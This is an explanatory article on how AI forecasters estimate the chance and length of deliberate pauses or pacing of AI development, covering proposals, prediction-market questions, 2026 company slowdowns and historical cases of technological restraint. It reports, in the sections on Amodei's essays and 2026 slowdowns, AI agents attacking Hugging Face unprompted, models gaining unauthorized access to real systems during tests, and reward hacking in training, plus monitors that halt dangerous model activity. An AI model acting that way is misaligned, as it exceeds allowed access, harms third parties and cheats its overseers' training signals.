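# How forecasters model political and institutional routes to a pause in AI development

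## What counts as a pause and why most AI forecasts leave it out

AI forecasting estimates when AI systems will reach particular abilities, how quickly they will improve, and how they will affect the world. Forecasters mostly work from technical and economic trends, such as the computing power used in training, company spending, and models' test scores. But people can also decide to slow AI down. A legislature could forbid large training runs, or rival companies could agree to hold back, and a bad enough accident could prompt either decision. Estimating how likely such decisions are and how much delay they would cause is a separate task, which some of the best-known forecasts of AI progress deliberately leave out.

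### Kinds of slowdown

A pause is a deliberate halt to some defined part of AI development. The usual example is a proposal that nobody carried out. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research would continue and existing products would stay on the market. It suggested setting the limit at a fixed amount of training computation, which most researchers accept as a rough measure of how powerful a model is.

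A moratorium is a pause that a law or treaty imposes. The 2023 letter included one as a fallback, for governments to enact if the labs did not stop quickly. A September 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, with more than 134,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything. The prohibition has no end date and would lift once there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The two requests are quite different for a forecaster because the first has a fixed length and the second could last a year or a century.

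Pacing means deliberately slowing AI progress without halting it, by choice or by government order. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a version based on computing budgets. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The share going to research on stronger capabilities, which starts at 64% in their example company, would have a ceiling. Training would continue, and the freed computing power would go to serving customers and to safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% ceiling from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the stage at which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster, by a year.

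A technical slowdown is slower progress that nobody chose. It could happen, for example, if growth in computing power slowed because chips, electricity or money ran short. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives an illustrative case in which AI that can complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. This four-year delay is longer than the one Larsen and Dean expect from their ceiling, though the milestones differ. A late milestone is therefore weak evidence of a pause by itself.

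### From the 2023 letter to "pacing the frontier"

The 2023 letter drew 31,810 signatures, but no pause followed. Its signatories wanted a six-month pause that was public and verifiable and included all the key actors. During those months, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, with outside auditors to enforce them, while policymakers built up regulators, liability law and public funding for safety research. The Future of Life Institute conceded that all this would take longer than six months, but hoped that a pause would help to gather the political will. It also suspected that the labs would welcome a pause but felt too much competitive pressure to start one.

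By the summer of 2026, some AI forecasters were themselves asking for delay. In July, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group prominent in the field, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models.

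Amodei thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of that period could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He says that studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models in 2026 do show the behaviour that safety researchers need to study, so a year of delay now gives them a year of useful work. This is a fair objection to the technical half of the 2023 plan, but a weaker one to the governance half, since a government can set up a regulator before models are capable of deception.

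Two developments changed Amodei's mind about speed. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he says had drastically accelerated progress since roughly that summer. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend).

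Amodei's plan has three steps. Each frontier company (one whose models are among the most capable) would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law hinders such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei said explicitly that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

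Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf grants that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of the scheme benefits Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revise any part that got in its way. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent for the embedded evaluators, but banks host supervisors because the government requires it. For a forecaster, an executive's support for slowing down is weaker evidence of an actual slowdown than a rule the company cannot drop, whatever the executive's motives.

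In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a second essay published in November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great. He also believes AI can be built safely, and said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. These are reasons not to want a pause more than evidence that one could not happen, and a forecast needs to assess whether one could happen.

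The AI Futures Project wants the halt that Amodei rejects. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international deal. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the competition allowed. Much of the disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. Amodei thinks a year or two would help a great deal, while Lifland thinks getting the risk very low needs many years, far more than the American lead over China, so a slowdown by the United States alone would use up that lead before the work was done.

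### Putting a probability on it

Three ideas from probability come up whenever someone tries to attach numbers to proposals like these.

A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. The 2023 letter named human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research (which can make viruses or bacteria more dangerous) and eugenics as technologies on which society had already "hit pause". To calculate a base rate for pauses, forecasters must also count the comparable technologies that nobody stopped.

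In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, a December 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, Oscar describes how long a panel of forecasters thought deliberate pacing might delay TED-AI. TED-AI, or top-expert-dominating AI, means systems at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecasters differed widely on one conditional probability, the chance of one event given that another has happened. Given a delay of at least one year, their estimates of the chance that it would reach two years ranged from 17% to 80%. People can agree fairly well that a slowdown might start and still disagree widely about whether it would last.

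The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate for the start of a pause stays at 2% a month, the chance of a pause starting within a year is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 21.5%. The rate can also change, and a serious accident could raise it suddenly.

### Who makes the forecasts

Panels are the most direct source, because someone can ask their members about politics. The panel in Oscar's post came from the Swift Centre, which assembles experienced generalist forecasters. Other panels consist of subject experts. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer in several rounds and can reconsider after seeing each other's answers. The experts, who answered before the events of 2026, thought it rather unlikely that governments would significantly restrict the development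 of ever larger and more capable models for safety reasons.

Prediction markets and crowd forecasting platforms gather estimates from many people and reward accuracy. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that in 2020 the median forecast on one such platform, Metaculus, was that human-level general AI would arrive in about 2070. By early 2026, the median had moved to about 2033. They find that these methods work well for short-term, well-specified questions. Questions about the distant future are harder, partly because a bet ties up the bettor's money until the question ends.

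Modelling groups use equations to forecast AI progress. The AI Futures Project's model of AI research uses computing power, human labour and the help AI gives programmers to predict when milestones will be reached. Epoch AI, another research group, tracks and extrapolates trends in computing and test scores.

Scenario writers instead tell a story with dates. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave *AI 2027* two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". They aimed for predictive accuracy and said they were not recommending either course. The same people often do several of these jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, for example, worked on both *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Project's model.

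These groups' record on AI progress may be a poor guide to how well they will forecast a pause. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. But whether a government halts AI development is much closer to the geopolitical questions on which superforecasters earned their record.

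### Forecasts with and without a pause

A no-pacing forecast gives the chance of reaching some milestone by some date on the assumption that no substantial deliberate slowdown takes place. An all-things-considered forecast drops the assumption and includes every cause of delay. Simple arithmetic connects the two:

P(milestone by date) = P(no slowdown) × P(milestone by date | no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(milestone by date | slowdown)

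The upright bar means "given". A no-pacing forecast supplies one of the four terms, the chance of the milestone given no slowdown. If that term is 60%, a slowdown has a 25% chance of happening, and a slowdown would cut the chance of the milestone to 20%, then the all-things-considered chance is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 50%. Using real forecasts, Oscar estimates that adding the Swift panel's delays to the AI Futures Project's dates makes the median for TED-AI 7 to 9 months later.

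Modellers stop at one term partly because the others are hard to get. Computing power and test scores come as long series of numbers to which a modeller can fit a curve, but no such series exists for political will. Trend extrapolation also assumes continuity, as Sarma and colleagues point out, and a ban would break the trend. Forecasts also affect what they predict, and an alarming one might provoke a slowdown that makes its dates wrong. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios. A group that tried to forecast the political response would have to include the response to its own publications.

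Most forecasts also leave out a pause because of how they are used. Someone deciding whether to support a pause wants to know what would happen without one, and a figure that already includes some chance of a pause makes the comparison harder. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask how timelines would change under different policies, because an official told only that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a particular action would change that chance. Similarly, the five scenarios in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* assume no policy intervention by that government, because officials are supposed to use them to test policies.

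Assuming no slowdown seems right for people choosing a policy, but for almost no one else. A researcher planning a three-year project, or an investor, has to account for the chance of a slowdown. Conditional forecasts are also hard to score. If governments imposed a slowdown in 2027 and TED-AI had not arrived two years later, nobody could tell whether the no-slowdown dates were accurate.

Readers regularly mistake a no-pacing forecast for a prediction of what will happen, and forecasters have not always made the difference clear. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that they had been unclear about which kind they were making. Their supporting documents implied that they had adjusted for slowdowns with non-technical causes, but they had not thought much about it, and some of them were explicitly assuming no such slowdowns. They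 said their dates would from then on assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which they consider more informative than guessing at various levels of slowdown. Plotting the group's older dates beside its newer ones therefore mixes the two kinds of forecast.

The condition is easy to miss in the group's next update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) state in the summary that they are "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", but the post's full title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", omits this. The post also calls its final estimates "all-things-considered", by which the group means that each author has corrected the model's output for things it omits, such as shortages of training data or mistakes in the modelling. These estimates still assume no slowdown. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a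 commentary on the update, Mowshowitz (2026) worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it was only a possibility, and reminded readers that pacing or a pause would lengthen the timelines.

A similar mistake is to subtract a model's date for a milestone from a market's date and treat the difference as the expected delay from politics. The market price does include traders' guess about a pause, because the question resolves when the milestone arrives, whatever the cause of any delay. But the platforms also use their own definitions of the milestone, often ones that are easier to meet, and these affect the difference too.

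The condition changed from progress as fast as is technically feasible in August to no *substantial* deliberate slowdown in November. Oscar reads the November wording as no more pacing than in the recent past. Some of the Swift forecasters thought that companies' existing voluntary measures might already have made a month of delay unavoidable. If they are right, the August condition has already failed, but the November one may still hold, depending on what "substantial" means.

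## Writing a question about a pause that can be settled

A forecasting question has to end as yes or no, so its resolution criteria, the written rules that decide the answer, must define words like "substantial" that an essay could leave vague. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back parts of their training for safety reasons in 2026, and whether either of them "paused" depends almost entirely on the criteria.

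A simple example is Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all…* (2024). The question would resolve as yes if, before 1 January 2026, at least one of the three companies announced a pause on all training runs above a certain size and cited safety reasons. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, a copy of the question on a play-money prediction market, includes the rule that "the length of the pause does not matter". The 85 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance at 2.5%, with a range of 1% to 5%.

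### How each choice moves the probability

The Metaculus question needed only one of three companies to pause. Suppose there are four companies, each with a 10% chance of pausing in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one pauses is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, while the chance that all four do is 0.01%. If they always move together, both chances are 10%. Real companies are somewhere in between, since OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work in the summer of 2026 after similar incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes pacing within one company, which the company can do alone, from pacing across the field, which needs coordination between government and industry. Forecasters can infer little about the chance of a slowdown across the field from a high chance that some company will pause.

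A question can also be hard to settle if it is unclear which companies count. Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* covers companies with a market capitalization above $100 billion or annual revenue above $50 billion. Read strictly, market capitalization applies only to publicly traded companies, so Anthropic could have qualified only through its revenue until its shares began trading in November 2026.

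The choice of activity probably matters more. Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, the terms of a contract on an American exchange for betting on events, covers a pause for safety reasons in developing or training "any model", or in "any other AI research". A pause by any one of xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind is enough. ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026) gives the price on 3 June 2026 as 10%, four times the Metaculus figure.

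The breadth of the contract does not explain the whole gap. Kalshi's contract also has a different list of companies and a different deadline, and traders had exchanged only about $5,000 on it in total. Prices also vary when the wording stays the same: Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question stood at 12% in one snapshot and 4% in another. Two Metaculus questions with the same deadline allow a cleaner comparison. Forecasters gave a 10% chance that three or more frontier labs would jointly commit to constrain their AI's capabilities, about four times the chance they gave to an actual halt by one lab.

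A question about deliberate slowdowns also has to exclude delays caused by broken software or late chip deliveries. Metaculus did this by requiring the company to cite safety. Anyone can check whether a company did so, but a company waiting for chips anyway could call the wait a safety measure. A rule about the company's real motive would exclude that case, but outsiders could rarely apply it. Question writers also need to decide whether "safety" includes security, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from thieves, because companies often do both kinds of work during the same delay.

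If a question sets no minimum length for a pause, very short interruptions can count. OpenAI's new monitoring system alerts staff to dangerous activity by its models, and staff are supposed to stop the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Fortune (2026) describes this as an automatic pause and reports that Anthropic has built a similar tool. A single such stop in a training run could arguably satisfy Kalshi's terms, and a company with good monitoring would "pause" more often than one without it. A 30-day minimum would exclude these cases, but also some pauses that many people would want to count.

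The last choice is what to compare the pause with. Questions on Metaculus and Kalshi are about whether something stopped. A writer can instead ask how much later a milestone arrives than it would have without the pause. By that measure, a little-noticed rule about research could have a large effect and a dramatic halt none.

### A legal ban, a monthly contract and months of delay

In the 2023 debate about pausing AI, one critic of long pauses gave a 10% to 50% chance that society would go much further and impose legal restrictions, with no fixed, predictable end date, that would delay the proliferation of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with laissez-faire. A temporary moratorium that governments kept extending would count, as would safety rules too strict for anyone to meet, even if the restrictions eventually ended.

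A ten-year legal ban got a higher probability than a company announcement of a pause of any length, but someone could hold both views without contradiction because the forecasts cover different periods. The Metaculus question about an announcement had a deadline less than two years after it opened, while the forecast of a ban had no deadline. At a constant hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance of such a ban reaches about 26% over 30 years. The forecast of a ban is much harder to score, because more than a decade would have to pass, and a judge would then have to estimate when advanced AI would have spread without the law.

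A contract at the other extreme ran for a single month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported its price on Polymarket, another prediction market, on 10 October. The article omitted the contract's rules, so readers could not tell whether "training" meant all training, or whether a pause already under way or a postponed run would count.

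The price is also hard to interpret because about three weeks of October remained. If Anthropic had a 40% chance of pausing in every three-week period, the chance of a pause within three months would be about 89%. Either traders expected something specific that month, or they were betting on a loose meaning of "pause". A company can stop one kind of training and use the same chips for something else, so a training pause need not hit the supply chain for chips and power, although 24/7 Wall St. told investors that a pause of any duration would.

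The platforms also settle doubtful cases differently. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a Kalshi staff member with good judgment decides whether events meet the criteria, while Polymarket has a more complicated procedure. The blog's example is a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would be "prevented from fulfilling his duties". Taken literally, that wording might cover half an hour stuck in an elevator. People could more reasonably disagree about whether a two-week halt to one kind of training counts as a pause.

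The Swift Centre's panel forecast how many months deliberate pacing would delay TED-AI. A delay counts whether it results from a law, a treaty or a company's own decision, even if no company announces anything. This avoids most arguments about what to call a pause, but people can still disagree about when TED-AI would have arrived without one.

### What the companies held back in 2026

The events of August to November are a good test of these definitions because they were real slowdowns that left most AI development running.

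OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the measures the company took after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored the work piece by piece. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the post appeared, but smaller runs continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that other research and work on customer products also continued.

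Anthropic's measures were narrower. After its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, it suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly suspended its own. For several weeks, it also stopped using higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models train. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, but some environments still needed manual review or a better monitoring tool.

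In late September, OpenAI announced what sounded like a broader pause. Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026) quotes an Associated Press report that the company had paused training of its latest models. The decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several more incidents from the summer.

Anthropic then postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. In the second of his two essays on pacing, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that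 Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on stronger capabilities.

### Which definitions these events meet

The table sets aside the deadlines. The Swift question has no row because its answer is a number of months.

| Definition | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, August | OpenAI, late September | Anthropic, from November |
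|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: all training runs above some size | Probably not | No | Possibly | Probably not |
| Legal limits lasting over ten years | No | No | No | No |
| Polymarket: Anthropic pauses training | No | Depends on the rules | No | Depends on the rules |
| Kalshi: any model or any AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

OpenAI's August pause comes close to the Metaculus wording. The company cited safety, announced the pause publicly and held back its largest planned run while smaller ones continued. But the statement covers only reinforcement learning. If a large pretraining run went ahead at the same time, OpenAI had not paused "all runs above a certain size". Setting that size just below the largest run would make holding back that one run count as a pause, but it would also turn almost any postponement into a pause, which is surely not what the forecasters had in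 mind when they gave 2.5%.

The September announcement is the best candidate. It refers to the latest models, not to a size, but the latest models often have the largest training runs. If OpenAI stopped all their training, a judge could reasonably settle the question as yes.

Anthropic's August measures do not qualify because the company chose which environments to stop by their risk, not by the size of the run. Its November postponement is harder to classify. If the next model was the only very large run Anthropic had planned, postponing it had the same effect as a pause on runs above that size. But Amodei wrote that the company had "delayed" pretraining, and in the same essay he rejected pausing AI development. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) used "paused" in its headline when sharing the news, so a judge who relied on headlines might settle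 the question differently from one who read the essay. The 14-day wait does not count under Metaculus' rule because it begins after training has ended.

For the Polymarket contract, dates matter as much as scope. Anthropic's summer pause began before October, and its postponement of pretraining began after October. Neither event counts if the rules required a new halt to all training, but an environment still waiting for review could have counted if the rules required only that some part of training be on hold during October.

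Kalshi's wording is so broad that earlier, less publicized measures might count too. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after it found signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards by cheating. In April it froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for about a month while it repaired them. The April freeze has a fair claim to be a pause in development for safety reasons, but Anthropic described it in its post of 31 August. When the contract traded at 10% in June, traders may have been estimating the chance of something that had already happened. (The contract counts only events after its issue, so this also depends on when Kalshi first listed it.)

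A writer could fix several of these problems by asking: "Before 1 January 2028, will Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI state publicly that, for at least 30 consecutive days and mainly for safety or security reasons, it halted or postponed every planned training run larger than any it had completed?" OpenAI's two-week pause would not count. Anthropic's postponement would count after 30 days if the company confirmed that it had held back every run of that size. The answer would be hard to verify because companies seldom publish the size of their runs, but the independent auditor that Larsen and Dean want for computing budgets could also certify it.

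### Delay compared with what would have happened

Even a well-written question about an event leaves out what most users of a forecast need to know. Someone adjusting a date for TED-AI needs to know how far the date moves, and an announcement is only a rough guide to that. Measuring delay also puts very different causes in the same unit. A treaty that delays TED-AI by four months has the same effect on the forecast as a series of company decisions that together delay it by four months.

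A pause can be much longer than the delay it causes. Suppose that company A would have reached TED-AI on 1 June 2028 and company B on 1 July. If A loses six weeks, it arrives on 13 July, after B, and the date of the world's first TED-AI moves by only 30 days. If A had already been behind B, that date would not have moved at all. This is a realistic problem for any pause by a single company because, as Amodei points out, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

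The 14-day wait may also delay research by less than 14 days. If each new model lets researchers work 25% faster than the last, then during a two-week wait they complete 14 days' worth of work at the old speed instead of 17.5. Once they can use the new model, they make up the missing 3.5 days' worth in 2.8 days. Over four generations of models, the total delay would be about 11 days rather than 56. If each new model speeds up research much more than this, the delay approaches the full wait.

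No one can observe when these companies would have reached TED-AI without the pause. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, a reader called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. If so, the delay could be close to zero even if the announcement was entirely true. The pause could also have brought TED-AI closer, because without its August repairs OpenAI might have suffered a worse incident and a longer shutdown. The right comparison is with what would have happened without the pause, which may not have been smooth progress.

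Forecasters also have to decide what counts as normal. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors. A forecaster could treat this as deliberate slowing or as an ordinary cost of building a dangerous product. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, not a fixed delay. This is a sensible way to run a lab, but it makes delay harder to measure. Once everyone expects companies to meet the higher standard, the time it takes becomes part of the normal schedule, and the measured delay shrinks even though development has not sped up.

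One way to settle a question about delay is to name a panel of judges in advance and ask them for an estimate after the event, with access to company plans if possible. The answer would still be an opinion, but forecasters would know whose opinion they had to predict. An easier method is to ask about something that can be calculated from records, such as the delay to a large run. If a company gave an auditor the planned start date of each large run, anyone with the auditor's figures could subtract it from the actual date. Forecasters would still have to convert the delay to a run into a delay to TED-AI.

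A third method is to have traders in a market forecast the date of TED-AI twice, once on condition that a pause happens and once on condition that it does not. The difference between the forecasts would not reliably measure the delay a pause causes, because companies and governments are more likely to pause when AI is advancing quickly and causing incidents. TED-AI could therefore arrive earlier in the cases with a pause than in those without one, even if every pause delayed it.

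## What earlier cases of technological restraint say about the odds

Forecasters can estimate a base rate for pauses from the history of other technologies by choosing a reference class, recording each case's features and outcome in a common format, counting the outcomes, and adjusting the result for the ways AI differs. Most of the disagreement is about which cases belong in the class and what counts as restraint.

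### Lists of restrained technologies

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued that technological restraint is common. She listed about ten kinds of valuable technology that she guessed were advancing or spreading far more slowly than they could because of safety or ethical concerns. For example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also pointed out that countries barely pursue human genetic modification, even though they have no explicit agreement to hold back. She concluded that the economic forces behind new technology are weaker than people think.

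AI Impacts then looked for cases more systematically. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects situations in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. A company that drops a product for fear of lawsuits would not qualify. By October 2023, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three investigated cases: nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It listed eleven more as plausible but uninvestigated, including airships and fracking.

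The legal scholar Matthijs Maas covered a much wider range of cases in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the academic site Verfassungsblog. His examples include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet computer network, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons that appeared and the treaties that failed better than the technologies that nobody built. He grants that restraint often resulted from cost, bureaucratic infighting or doubt that the technology would work.

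At least one AI forecast already uses historical cases as evidence. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) multiplies the probabilities of several necessary conditions, one of which is that nobody purposely slows AI progress. It cites technologies that societies could have had but did without, such as the wheel in Mesoamerica and ice in European drinks. These examples are poor evidence about a pause because they don't involve governments restricting a technology over its dangers.

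### Eight cases

The closest parallel to the pause that the 2023 letter requested is the moratorium on some recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) asked scientists to stop certain experiments until a conference could assess the risks. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the moratorium, the first voluntary one in the history of science. It ended after seven months, in February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety guidelines. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that the US National Institutes of Health then made the guidelines a condition of funding and loosened them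 as evidence came in, until they constrained very little.

In October 2014, the US government stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, and staff had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. The pause did not apply to laboratories funded by other countries. It ended after 38 months, in December 2017, when the government adopted a review process for risky proposals. In May 2025, an executive order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work.

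It is uncertain what triggered the American halt in nuclear power. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study of nuclear power, finds that American companies completed no reactor begun between 1978 and 2013. New projects were therefore drying up before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, from which people often date the halt. Tightening regulation had already raised costs. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build and cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. The link to an accident is clearer in Italy, where voters turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum after Chernobyl and the country closed all four of its plants by 1990. Germany closed its last plants in April 2023, twelve years after the Fukushima accident in Japan. France kept building and gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors. Some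 phase-outs have also ended, as in Belgium, which repealed its phase-out law in 2025.

The US Congress cut off funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner in March 1971, after campaigns about its cost, noise and effect on the atmosphere. Two years later, regulators banned civil supersonic flight over American land. The ban was still in force in June 2025, when the president ordered regulators to repeal it. Britain and France flew their own supersonic airliner, Concorde, from 1976 to 2003.

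Many governments banned human cloning after Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep. Karpf recalls in *The myth of technological inevitability* that WIRED magazine spent the next five years telling readers that human cloning was the future and they should get used to it. There is still no confirmed case of a cloned human. Restraint on heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways its descendants can inherit, has had one famous breach. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that he had edited twin girls as embryos, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

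President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, partly because his advisers saw little use for them in a country with nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned their development and production but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, as Russia's president acknowledged in 1992.

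The Baruch Plan of June 1946 was an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work everywhere under an international authority, after which the United States would give up its bombs. Soviet negotiators wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not accept penalties they could not veto. The talks stalled, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It includes the argument that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. It also finds that a new technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically viable, though most of them fail.

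Geoengineering means deliberately altering the planet's environment to counteract global warming, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Scientists had proposed it by 1974, but an informal taboo kept research scarce until a prominent scientist broke it in 2006. The number of papers then grew more than twentyfold within two years, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* Outdoor experiments still meet strong opposition, and Harvard researchers gave up on a small balloon experiment in 2024.

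The table shows the features of each case that are most relevant to AI, as they stood when the restraint began. The entries are rough judgements, and another forecaster might change several of them.

| Case | Commercial value | Military value | Who could do it | Ease of detection | Visible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Low so far | Uncertain | Dozens of laboratories | Hard | None |
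| Gain-of-function | Low | Some | Dozens of laboratories | Easy for US grants, hard elsewhere | Laboratory accidents |
| Nuclear power | High | Indirect | Dozens of states | Very easy | Reactor accidents |
| Supersonic airliners | Doubtful | Low | Three national or joint programmes | Very easy | Noise |
| Human cloning and heritable editing | Low and slow | Low | Many clinics | Hard before a birth | Failed animal clones |
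| Biological weapons | None | Disputed | Many states | Very hard | Little |
| Atomic bombs (Baruch Plan) | Some, through nuclear power | Very high | One state, with a rival close behind | Hard without inspectors | Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| Geoengineering | Low for any one company | Low | Many states | Easy at full scale | None |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | Very high | High | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Large data centres are easy to see, but their use is not | Incidents with limited damage |

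Atomic bombs did by far the most visible harm and were restrained the least. The technologies that every leading actor left alone, at least for a while, offered little immediate payoff to anyone. AI's immediate payoff makes it look more like the bomb than like cloning, although the small number of frontier companies would make a pause easier to arrange.

### Stopping research and stopping use

Restraint on research affects a forecast of AI progress differently from restraint on deployment (the use or sale of a technology). The recombinant DNA moratorium and the geoengineering taboo kept scientists from doing experiments they would have learned from, whereas the nuclear phase-outs and the ban on supersonic flight over land restricted the use of machines that engineers already knew how to build.

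A limit on deployment can slow research indirectly. AI Impacts points out that nuclear plants at first got cheaper by a constant fraction each time total capacity doubled, as new technologies usually do. When construction slowed after about 1970, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply and safely, and the high costs then discouraged further construction.

AI has already had a small case of a ban on deployment. Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023 over privacy concerns, with no obvious effect on the pace of AI research. A longer and wider ban would cut the revenue that pays for chips. But a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one, so a ban on releases might leave the fastest route to TED-AI open. AI Impacts is also very uncertain how far limits on deployment would hinder the development of dangerous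 AI. Forecasts of TED-AI should therefore give less weight to the nuclear phase-outs than to the research moratoria, which are rarer. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, which its author calls very lightly researched, counts at least two occasions when scientists called for a moratorium until a meeting could sort out the issues.

### How long restraint lasts

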